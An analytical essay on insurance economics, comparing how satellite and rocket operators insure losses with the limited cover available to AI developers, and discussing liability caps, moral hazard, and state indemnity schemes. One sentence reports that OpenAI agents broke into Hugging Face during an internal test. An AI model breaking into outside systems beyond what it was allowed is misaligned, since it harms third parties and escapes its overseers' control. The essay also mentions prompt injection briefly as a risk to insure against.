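Constellation owners mostly choose to go without insurance because their yearly losses are fairly predictable. The owner of one $300 million satellite with a 1% annual chance of total loss expects to lose $3 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $30 million. If a constellation has 1,000 satellites that cost $1 million each to build and launch, and 3% fail every year, its owner expects to lose $30 million a year. The standard deviation is only about $5 million, as long as the satellites fail independently.

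An insurer with expenses of 15% of the premium would have to charge more than $35 million to cover the constellation. The owner would pay over $5 million a year to remove a variation in its losses of about the same size. Launching spares makes more sense, and de Selding traces the decline in demand for cover to operators who began doing this around 2013. In effect, these owners pool the risk of their own satellites, as an insurer would.

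The share of launches that carry insurance has fallen from about 60% to about 20%, but the number of insured launches may not have fallen. If total launches tripled over the same period, that number stayed the same. SpaceX's launches of its own satellites raise the total without adding many policies. The difference matters to insurers because customers who stop buying have judged cover too expensive, whereas new operators who never bought it may just not need it.

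SpaceX, the largest satellite operator, filed a prospectus on 1 June before selling shares to the public. In that document, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company states, "We do not typically obtain insurance coverage for our satellites, payloads, or launch vehicles". It adds that it therefore bears the full cost of losing them. It also warns that repeated failures could make it harder for its customers to insure their launches at competitive rates, so it expects other companies to keep buying such insurance.

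Intelligent Insurer's *Flying naked* (2026) calls SpaceX underinsured and describes this as a tradition of Elon Musk's businesses. For single satellites the criticism seems unfair, since a policy would cost SpaceX more on average than the failures do.

The criticism is stronger for losses that spares can't absorb. SpaceX warns in the same filing that a cyberattack or other hostile act could disable a significant number of its satellites and set off a chain of collisions that would leave its orbits unusable for a long time. If it had 10,000 satellites that cost $1 million each to replace, losing them all would cost $10 billion, not counting lost income. The whole space insurance market has a capacity of well under $1 billion, so even if every space insurer put up its maximum, SpaceX could insure less than a tenth of the network. SpaceX can get a price for insuring everyday failures and chooses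 not to buy, but the space market couldn't sell it enough cover for the loss of the network at any price.

SpaceX also develops AI, having acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in a merger that took effect on 2 February 2026. Its policy of paying for its own losses may appeal to the managers of the AI business, but much of the loss from AI could fall on the public. The sentence in the prospectus is about hardware, so it doesn't show how SpaceX insures the harm its models might cause.

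### How AI developers pay for their own losses

A company can also formalise self-insurance by setting up a captive, an insurer it owns that mainly covers the company itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so. CSIS calls a captive a "balance sheet partition" because the money for claims still comes from the parent company unless the captive buys reinsurance. A captive with $500 million can pay a $500 million claim, but so could the developer if it had kept the money.

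According to EconoFact, OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance for new AI risks as its lawsuits might require, and some AI companies responded by considering whether to set aside investors' money for claims. They did so because they were running out of insurance to buy, whereas SpaceX never looked for much.

The best-known loss so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet. EconoFact says the company was reportedly using some of its own funds, but that its share was unclear. Sellers, writing after Anthropic's prospectus appeared in October 2026, says the company's insurance didn't cover the full settlement. Insurers most likely paid part of it, but nobody outside the company seems to know how much.

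Anthropic could afford the settlement, which is about 9% of its $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The same revenue would cover about a third of a $50 billion loss, Trout and colleagues' threshold for a societal-scale risk, even if Anthropic spent nothing on anything else. Its ability to pay the settlement is therefore little evidence that it could pay for a catastrophe.

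Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A clinic that spends $20,000 a year on a model and loses a $2 million lawsuit because of it could recover at most $20,000 from the developer. If its insurer has added an AI exclusion, the clinic has to pay the rest itself. Large customers sometimes accept these terms reluctantly, because only a few companies sell the most capable models.

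Copyright is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, promises to pay certain losses of other parties without limit. Such promises would worry an insurer because one ruling against a model could trigger them for many customers at once.

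These terms shift ordinary AI losses from the few companies that know the models best to thousands of customers who know them least, and those customers then ask insurers for cover. The cap does not apply to people who have no contract with the developer, so the developer still owes them the full amount.

### Policies with a $50 million limit

AI cover is available in small amounts. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, sells policies of up to $25 million per customer for inaccurate or underperforming AI. AIUC insures AI agents for up to $50 million. The British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven products in June 2026. Testudo started selling policies in January that cover companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. The state-controlled insurer PICC has tested cover in China for AI that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation.

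Some of these products leave out the customers who need them most. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use another company's, such as ChatGPT. These users can't tell an underwriter how the developer trained and tested the model.

OpenAI has bought more cover than any of these limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, apparently a copy of the same article. Even $300 million is only about as much as space insurers will readily compete to provide for a single satellite, and it would have covered a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

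Some kinds of cover have never been offered. A mild example in space is cover for the income an owner loses when a satellite fails, for which Schöffski and Wegener found no standard policy. Insurers routinely cover a factory's lost profits after a fire, so they could probably have priced this cover too. Orbiting data centres may also go without cover. SpaceX says that nobody has ever operated one, and that any hardware that fails could be lost for good because crews couldn't easily reach it. An insurer would have no flight record to use, though it could set a fixed maximum payout, as it does for any new satellite.

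Cover for a catastrophe caused by AI is a harder case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October so that it could sell shares to the public, lists as a risk that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, the filing also warns that a single insurer, or even the entire insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

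Cover may be missing either because insurers lack the expertise to price the risk or because they lack the capacity to take it on. In the second case, they may know the price but not have enough money to back the policy.

The filing is weak evidence for either. Companies list everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, because investors can sue over risks it left out, and the word "may" commits Anthropic to nothing. The filing also doesn't describe an application that insurers rejected. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon is a better source. He told the Financial Times, "We don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models, and said that insurers can't afford one mistake that turns into thousands of claims. His statement is more credible because brokers earn commission on the policies they arrange, which gives them a reason to say that cover is available.

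Kalinich's answer was about capacity, and the earlier example of a $10 billion policy suggests he is right to put it first. An insurer that held the whole $10 billion in reserve would charge between $1 billion and $1.1 billion a year if the annual odds of a disaster were anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and only $1.5 billion if they were 1 in 20. To set a premium, an insurer with that much to set aside would need to know only that a disaster was unlikely in any given year.

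A large developer could afford the premium. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 15 times a $1.1 billion premium. But a developer that believes the odds are 1 in 10,000 would be paying $1 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, mostly for the benefit of strangers. It would almost certainly refuse. Buyers may therefore be as responsible as insurers for the lack of catastrophe cover.

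If a risk couldn't be priced, we would expect different evidence, such as a developer offering $1 billion a year for $10 billion of cover and still finding no willing insurers. No developer is publicly known to have made such an offer.

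## Whether insurers make operators safer

An insurer that has sold a large policy wants its customer to have fewer accidents. Critics have objected to every step of the argument that insurance achieves this. According to that argument, a company buys insurance because it has to pay for the harm it does to other people. The insurer sets the premium according to the company's risk, and the company can't easily hide how it behaves. It therefore takes more care in order to lower its premium.

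### Who can make a developer pay

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the suggestion, in advice to California about regulating AI, that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of their accidents. A company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has nothing to insure, so the law has to make it liable first.

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm their models cause. The law he signed a year later instead requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, and limits fines to $1 million a violation (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

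Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but they usually have to prove carelessness, which courts often judge by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering every developer could therefore hold down claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low. He would make developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless.

According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, nobody could sue over human extinction, and a bad enough catastrophe could stop the legal system from working. Satellite insurers don't have this problem, because an owner whose satellite fails bears the loss whether or not anyone is legally liable.

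### A $50 billion company and a $500 billion disaster

A judgment-proof company, one that could not pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little reason to prevent that harm or to insure against it. The economist Steven Shavell did much of the standard work on this problem.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. Now suppose extra testing, costing $100 million a year, would halve the risk.

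| Who benefits from the testing | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Everyone together | $250 million |
| The company, without insurance | $25 million |
| The company, with $20 billion of cover priced by risk | $35 million |

The testing is worth two and a half times what it costs, but the company has no financial reason to do it. The company would not insure the whole harm either, because a $500 billion policy, if anyone sold one, would cost at least $500 million a year and remove an expected loss of $50 million.

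The last row uses $20 billion because Trout thinks no company today has more total cover than that. The premium would be at least $20 million, and testing would cut it by $10 million. The company would still lose its own $50 billion in the disaster, because the harm would be far larger than the company's value and the policy combined. So insurance raises what the company saves by testing from $25 million to $35 million, which is still less than the testing costs.

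Insurance can add much more to a small developer's incentive to reduce risk. If a company worth $1 billion could cause $20 billion of harm at the same odds, halving the risk would save it $500,000 a year without insurance and $10 million with full cover. It wouldn't buy that cover voluntarily, though, because it would pay $20 million a year to remove an expected loss of $1 million.

Trout reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by looking at developers' finances. Google or Microsoft could easily absorb a $20 billion liability, but it could bankrupt several start-ups. He was unsure about Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could now pay $20 billion in cash. It could pay about a quarter of a $500 billion liability. It has also committed roughly $800 billion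 to computing, so it could pay less if other creditors were paid first. Its $965 billion valuation, reported in June by Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), would do little to help compensate victims, because the shares would be worth much less after such a disaster.

The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that a company near bankruptcy gets its safety measures at a discount, because it would lose that money in a disaster anyway. The discount equals the chance of the disaster, which is 0.1% here, so Shavell could reasonably ignore it for rare catastrophes.

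### What a satellite owner saves by testing

Insurance can also make a customer less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose the owner of a $300 million satellite could pay $2 million for extra tests that cut the chance of losing it from 10% to 9%.

| The owner's insurance | Expected saving from the tests |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million |
| Full cover, at a premium that ignores the tests | Nothing |
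| The same, but the owner bears the first 10% of the loss | $0.3 million |
| Full cover, at a premium that reflects the tests | $3 million |

An uninsured owner would run the tests, but an owner paying a flat premium wouldn't, even with a 10% deductible. The deductible would have to be $200 million, or two-thirds of the satellite's value, to make the tests worthwhile on its own. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz say that a deductible should count as an absence of insurance. Trout replies that small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests, and cites evidence from health insurance. That seems more likely for patients than for a company whose engineers can do this calculation.

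Real satellite owners have another reason to be careful, because standard policies don't cover lost income. If a failure also cost this owner $100 million in revenue, the tests would save another $1 million on average, even under full cover with a flat premium.

### Cyber insurers and their questionnaires

A premium can reflect the tests only if the insurer knows about them and can judge their value. Cyber insurers have had this problem for two decades. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping companies would improve their security to get cheaper cover.

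*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurers have largely failed to make companies more secure. Most insurers base the premium on a company's revenue and industry, so better security doesn't lower it. They do ask dozens of questions about security, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they raised premiums sharply.

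Insurers sometimes even help hide what happened in a security breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods have written about how lawyers' confidentiality rules undermine security. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how an insurer may provide lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to lose a lawsuit, but it learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

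Trout thinks the record has recently improved, because insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making that protection standard. Both accounts of cyber insurance could be right, since a required protection sets a minimum and a premium based on revenue gives companies no reason to go beyond it. Companies also had other reasons to add protection, including ransomware attacks. Comparing similar companies with and without insurance would help settle the matter, but neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff offer such a comparison.

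Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks. Trout agrees that premiums may be crude, but argues that a premium based on size still rises as a developer sells its models more widely, which would discourage reckless growth even if it didn't reward care.

### Two days of revenue

Even a well-informed insurer has to offer a discount large enough to influence the operator. Trout favours policies of $2 billion or more for catastrophes. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so the premium would be a little over two days' revenue. A 50% discount for safety would save the company about one day's revenue.

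A developer could easily lose more than that by postponing a release. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position, according to EconoTimes. It also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. So a company can believe its technology could be dangerous and still have strong commercial reasons to release it quickly.

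An insurer has more power when it can refuse cover to a company that needs it. Trout notes that developers practically have to carry general liability and cyber insurance to sell to large businesses. If the insurers selling those policies required a safety practice, a developer would find it hard to refuse. It could look for an insurer without that requirement, unless every insurer had it.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

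The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that insurers can know more about safety than the government or their own customers. A factory owner knows which precautions the factory takes, but an insurer that has handled many claims knows better how much each one helps. Once the insurer has collected the premium, it also keeps the money it would have paid in claims for any accident it prevents.

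Ben-Shahar and Logue's best example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing cars without one, so the drivers who buy it get only some of the benefit, and too few do. An insurer covers many of the other cars too, which gives it a reason to subsidise the device, and insurers often take 20% off the premium for drivers who install it. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite evidence that insurers have made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms, by charging employers according to their accident records.

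Abraham and Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers' efforts to make customers safer mostly offset the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. In the satellite example, when the insurer priced the tests perfectly, the owner saved $3 million, exactly what it would have saved without insurance. The insurer had only restored the incentive that insurance had weakened. An insurer can make an owner safer than it would be uninsured only if the insurer knows something the owner doesn't, or if the owner had too little reason to be careful in the first place. Competition also discourages insurers from paying to make their customers safer, because a rival can then offer those customers a lower premium.

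The evidence that Trout collects is mixed:

- One study linked car insurance to more road deaths.
- Insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct.
- Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly teach them how to avoid lawsuits.
- American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. They were safer than average to begin with, so the result may not apply to drivers who would refuse.

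Even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and scholars on both sides rate mutuals highly. They disagree mainly about how often insurers reduce losses.

### Trout's framework

Trout tries to predict where insurers will help. He first considers how far uninsured companies fall short of proper care, since insurers can't do much to improve companies that are already careful. He then considers how hard insurers will work to close that gap.

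When a product injures its buyers, customers go elsewhere, so the company has a reason to make it safer whether or not it has insurance. Trout therefore expects insurers to improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and harm people who aren't customers. Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance seems to do little to prevent small, frequent leaks, and sometimes makes them worse, but it appears to reduce disasters such as oil spills.

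He finds several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. They are racing for a huge market. Each pays for its own safety research while rivals share the benefit. One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, much as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident turned Americans against nuclear power. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

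Trout had argued in earlier work that the judgment-proof problem was the main one, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If $80 billion wouldn't change their behaviour, a premium of $200 million probably wouldn't either, so Trout's case has to depend on the insurer's other tools, such as inspections, joint safety research and refusing cover.

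The table applies his four conditions for a hard-working insurer to both industries.

| | Insurers do most when | Satellites | Catastrophe cover for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | They are few and large | Yes | Yes |
| Risk | Losses are big, the technology changes slowly and liability is clear | Yes, and liability hardly matters | Losses are big, but models change quickly and liability is unclear |
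| Insurers | They specialise, or their customers own them | Specialist teams | No such insurer yet |
| Market | One insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety work | No, up to 40 share a policy | Yes, if developers formed one mutual |

The last row matters because all the insurers on a policy share the savings from any one insurer's advice. If an insurer with 5% of a $300 million policy gave advice that cut the chance of failure by one percentage point, expected claims would fall by $3 million, but that insurer would save only $150,000.

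Trout's model for AI insurance is nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another. An operator has to belong to the institute to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the inspection results affect its premium. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. But the operators already had liability insurance from a pool of ordinary insurers before the accident, and federal regulators could always take away a licence, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance. Trout acknowledges that the accident supports the sceptics, though he thinks it also shows that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers.

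Trout is more impressed by how well nuclear insurers estimated the danger. In the 1970s they put the odds of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, compared with 1 in 20,000 in a government report. He says the insurers were within the right order of magnitude. That means the true figure could still be anywhere between about 1 in 40 and 1 in 4,000. An estimate that rough might be enough to keep an insurer solvent, but it would be a poor basis for rewarding a careful operator.

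His framework is mostly theoretical, and he doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. It predicts that satellite insurers will examine their customers closely but find little carelessness to correct.

### What space insurers demanded

Space insurers examine their customers closely, especially after losses. The FAA reported that technical requirements became stricter after the failures of the mid-1980s and again after those of 1998 to 2001. It said the higher deductibles of 2002 were meant to make customers do everything possible to reduce risk. Insurers' demand for a few successful flights from each new rocket gave launch companies a reason to make those flights work, but the companies already had a much stronger reason, because customers avoid rockets that fail.

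There is little evidence that insurers made satellites safer. The FAA's review doesn't name any rocket or satellite that a manufacturer changed because insurers asked, and other published accounts of the market don't seem to either. When Boeing changed its later 702 and mPOWER satellites, it was correcting known faults for customers who had good reason to complain. Insurers did press for safety when they demanded investigations into Chinese rocket failures, but their demand also helped bring about the export rules.

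The lack of examples doesn't prove that insurers had no influence. Underwriters question manufacturers in private, and if a manufacturer fixes a weak part before the insurers agree to the policy, outsiders may never hear about it.

Failure rates can't settle whether insurers make operators safer. In the five years before September 2008, after underwriters had become stricter, launch failures cost insurers about 4% of the sums they had insured, compared with Gould and Linden's historical figure of 7%. If each launch was insured for around $200 million, insurers would have covered roughly a hundred launches. With that many launches and a true failure rate still at 7%, they would have seen four or fewer failures about one time in six. Any real improvement could also have come from rockets with longer flight histories.

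Insurers also demanded less of operators when they were short of business. In the soft markets of 1998 and 2026, they were more willing to insure untried technology. Trout expects insurers in general to do the same, because a customer can more easily refuse an inspection when other insurers are competing for the premium. AI insurers could therefore relax their safety conditions in a soft market even as models became more dangerous.

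### What AI insurers require

AI insurers publish little about the conditions in their policies. The clearest examples are the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents and Munich Re's performance guarantee, which should cost less for a more accurate model. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can offer such guarantees for narrow uses, where they have some past data. They doubt that the method extends to the dangers people usually associate with AI safety.

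Other requirements are still proposals. Trout suggests that insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. He also wants them to require a robust safety standard before selling any policy. Insurers would need some way to check compliance, and CSIS says the cyber market matured without developing a way to do this.

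The existing conditions mostly concern ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer to a customer. Trout thinks insurers are least needed for these accidents, because dissatisfied customers can leave. He considers it almost certain that developers' current policies exclude catastrophes involving warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer that won't pay for a disaster has no financial reason to inspect the work that might cause it.

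Conditions on products would also miss some of the risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test, so a certificate for agents that customers use wouldn't have covered them. An insurer worried about that kind of accident would have to set conditions on how a developer isolates and monitors models during its own research.

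## Catastrophic harm to strangers and the role of the state

Insurers have offered almost no cover for catastrophes that AI might cause. Since 1988, American law has required rocket launch companies to insure against harming the public, because rockets fly over people who have no stake in them. The government promises to pay part of any loss that exceeds this insurance.

### Who pays if a rocket hits a town

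The government might have to pay something anyway. Under treaties from 1967 and 1972, a country is liable when a rocket it launched damages another country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). For damage on the ground, the country is liable even if no one was careless and a private company owned the rocket.

The 1988 law also had a commercial purpose. Liability insurance had become scarce and expensive, and American launch companies had begun competing with European, Chinese and Soviet rockets. *More than a Wing and a Prayer* (Brennan, Kousky and Macauley, 2009), a study for the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the law as a compromise. The companies wanted subsidies, which many in Washington opposed, and Congress instead gave them an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability.

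| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount per launch |
|---|---|---|
| First | The launch company's insurer | Whatever the FAA requires, up to $500 million |
| Next | The US government, if Congress votes the money | Up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today |
| The rest | The launch company | No limit |

The first amount comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, as it stood in August 2026. The second comes from the statute, which a legal website reprints as PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. The Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) put the government's maximum at $3.1 billion for 2017, and $4 billion is that figure roughly adjusted for inflation.

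The government's promise covers launches for which companies apply for a licence by 30 September 2028. Congress meant it to last five years, until the industry could manage alone, but has extended it nine times since 1999.

Even while the promise lasts, payment isn't automatic. If a court finding suggests that claims will exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate has to consider the plan within 60 days, with at most ten hours of debate and no amendments, but can still reject it. Brennan and colleagues expect that Congress would pay, because governments nearly always help after a disaster. The government won't pay for harm that the launch company caused by wilful misconduct.

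### Fourteen casualties

The FAA sets the required insurance by estimating the "maximum probable loss". Despite the name, this isn't the worst accident that could happen. It is the largest loss to the public that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. (For damage to government property and staff, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and the company never has to buy more than $100 million of cover.)

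According to GAO, the FAA simulates many possible accidents to find how many people the rocket could kill or seriously injure at those odds. It then multiplies by $3 million per casualty and adds 25% for damaged property:

required insurance = casualties × $3 million × 1.25

The average requirement on the licences it issued in 2016 was about $51 million, which corresponds to 14 casualties. The $500 million ceiling corresponds to 133.

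GAO criticized the FAA for not updating the $3 million figure, which may be too low and so leave taxpayers with more of the risk. It also criticized the FAA for changing its simulation method without checking whether 1 in 10 million was still the right threshold for dividing the loss between insurers and the government.

A launch company never has to buy more insurance than the world market offers "at reasonable cost", so the FAA could require less when insurance is scarce or expensive, even if the rocket is no safer. The same rule for AI would limit compulsory cover to what insurers were willing to sell at a reasonable cost.

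The launch rules protect victims better than an ordinary policy would. An insurer can refuse a satellite owner's claim if the owner deliberately hid a fault, but a launch company's insurer has to pay injured strangers even if the company broke the policy's conditions or never paid the premium. The policy must pay from the first dollar, unless the company has set aside money for a deductible, and it must list every exclusion. If an exclusion is usual for that type of insurance, the government may pay the excluded claims. Under a similar rule for AI, insurers could not cite a developer's concealment to avoid paying people its model had harmed, but they would charge more for taking that risk.

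Everyone involved in a launch also has to agree not to sue the others. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services* and the sections that follow it, the launch company, its customers and their contractors each bear their own losses and those of their employees. If the rocket explodes, the satellite owner can't sue the company that built the engine. The waivers keep the insurance money for outsiders and prevent years of litigation, though they remove one reason for the engine maker to be careful.

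For a launch into orbit, the compulsory cover normally ends 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket, so it wouldn't pay if the satellite fell on somebody years later.

### A promise the government has never had to keep

In 2012 GAO told Congress that no claim by a member of the public had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, and there is no known case since. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) reports 730 licensed launches by private companies between January 1989 and September 2024.

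That is a good record, but it provides almost no evidence for the odds that the FAA uses, which come entirely from simulations. By the rule of three, 730 launches without a disaster show with 95% confidence that the chance of a disaster is below about 1 in 240 per launch. To show that it is below 1 in 10 million, American companies would need 30 million launches without a disaster, which would take nearly 200,000 years at the 2024 rate.

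If the simulations are right, the government's promise is worth about $150 per launch, which Brennan and colleagues calculated by multiplying a probability of 1 in 10 million by $1.5 billion. They were puzzled that companies had lobbied so hard for something worth so little. Either the companies were extremely afraid of a catastrophe, or they thought one was far more likely than the government estimated.

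Other countries have had worse accidents. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed near a village soon after launch, killing six people by the official count. Foreign news reports suggested that many more died, but the Chinese government disputes this.

Two governments negotiated the best-known payment for damage from space without involving insurers. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the clean-up, claimed 6 million, and in 1981 accepted 3 million from the Soviet Union, so Canadian taxpayers paid most of the cost.

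Space insurers have therefore never had to pay for a public catastrophe. They have repeatedly paid hundreds of millions of dollars for lost satellites and often stayed in the market afterwards. Nobody knows whether they would do the same after a rocket killed a hundred people.

### Why sharing the cost can weaken care

In American launches, the company builds the rocket, but military officers usually decide whether to destroy it if it goes off course, so both affect the danger to the public. Brennan and colleagues asked whether dividing the cost of an accident between the two gives each enough reason to be careful.

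Suppose the company is responsible for losses up to a limit M and the government for anything above it. Each wants to keep its own share of the harm and its own spending on safety as low as possible:

- The company minimises the expected value of min(x, M), plus its own safety spending.
- The government minimises the expected value of max(x − M, 0), plus its own safety spending.

Here x is the harm to the public. Society would want both to minimise the expected value of all of x, plus both kinds of spending. (The formula in the paper leaves out the M that the company still owes when the harm is larger than M. Putting it back doesn't change the conclusion, provided the company's precautions reduce the expected harm above M.)

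This example uses invented odds much worse than the FAA's. Suppose M is $100 million and a launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. Extra checks on the rocket would cost the company $300,000 and halve that chance, which would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. But the company would save only $50,000, so it has no financial reason to make the checks.

The government has the opposite problem with smaller accidents. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of an $80 million accident, and the range could halve that chance by spending $300,000 on better tracking. This would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, but all of it is below M, so the government would save nothing.

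If one side's precautions can replace the other's, one side may do more to make up for the other's neglect, but total care still falls short of the ideal.

Brennan and colleagues suggest instead that the government pay for all the harm if the company had met a standard of due care, and for none of it otherwise. The company would then meet the standard to escape liability, and the government would have a reason to prevent every accident. The rule works only if the government can tell afterwards whether the company was careful. It would also lead to too many launches, because even a careful launch involves some risk to the public that the company wouldn't pay for.

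They are cautious about their own model. Politicians would fear public anger after an accident more than the cost to taxpayers, and safety regulations may leave the company little choice about how careful to be. The prospect of losing its rocket, its reputation and perhaps its customer's satellite could also be reason enough for the company to take care.

A launch company protects the public partly by protecting its own property, because a rocket that destroys a town is destroyed too. That incentive is much weaker for AI developers, who would still have their model if a criminal used it to make a weapon.

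The due-care rule would also be hard to apply to AI. Auditors can check whether a developer followed a list of precautions, but nobody yet knows which precautions are enough to prevent a catastrophe. A developer could follow the whole list, release a dangerous model and leave taxpayers with the entire cost.

### Reactors and terrorist attacks

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of nuclear accidents differently. According to Tolliver and colleagues, each nuclear plant has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a further 5% if necessary. With 95 reactors, the total, including the plant's own insurance and the extra 5%, is about $16.3 billion, more than 300 times the average insurance that the FAA required for a launch in 2016.

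*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the law also limits the industry's liability to the insurance available. Congress has said it would consider further compensation if damages exceeded that limit, but it has guaranteed no amount. Insurers have paid $522 million on 243 claims since 1957, including $71 million for Three Mile Island, and operators have never had to pay into the shared pool.

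Nuclear operators may have to pay for one another's accidents, so each has a financial reason to want the others to be careful. In the launch scheme, taxpayers have that interest instead, but they can't inspect rockets. The nuclear pool has its own limitation, because an operator that caused an accident would pay no more into it than a blameless one with the same number of reactors.

The terrorism programme leaves the largest losses with taxpayers. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines. The government pays 80% of the remainder, until the total reaches $100 billion in a year. It charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders. No attack has yet qualified for payment.

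Brennan and colleagues observe that Congress meant all three schemes to be temporary but has kept extending them. The extensions could mean that subsidies are hard to take away, or that private insurers were never going to cover such losses alone.

### Trout's compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a rule for frontier AI modeled on nuclear liability law. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. No one else would be liable, not even the cloud company or the business using the model. The rule would also cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

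Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also argues that a company can't pay more than it has, so a cap well above its worth, combined with insurance, still leaves more money for victims than they have now. He thinks raising the cap much above about $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them do less.

He doesn't say how much of the $200 billion a developer would have to insure. In 2025 he favoured policies of $2 billion or more, which would start at 1% of that amount. Private insurers could not absorb most of the $200 billion.

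If only developers are liable, insurers need to cover the risk once, not several times along the supply chain. Trout also thinks developers can prevent accidents most cheaply, because customers have less control as AI systems become more autonomous. But a customer who connects an AI agent to a power station without any safeguards would escape liability for any resulting harm. A developer that had published its model's weights would be liable for copies it could neither monitor nor withdraw, and this might stop developers from releasing powerful open models.

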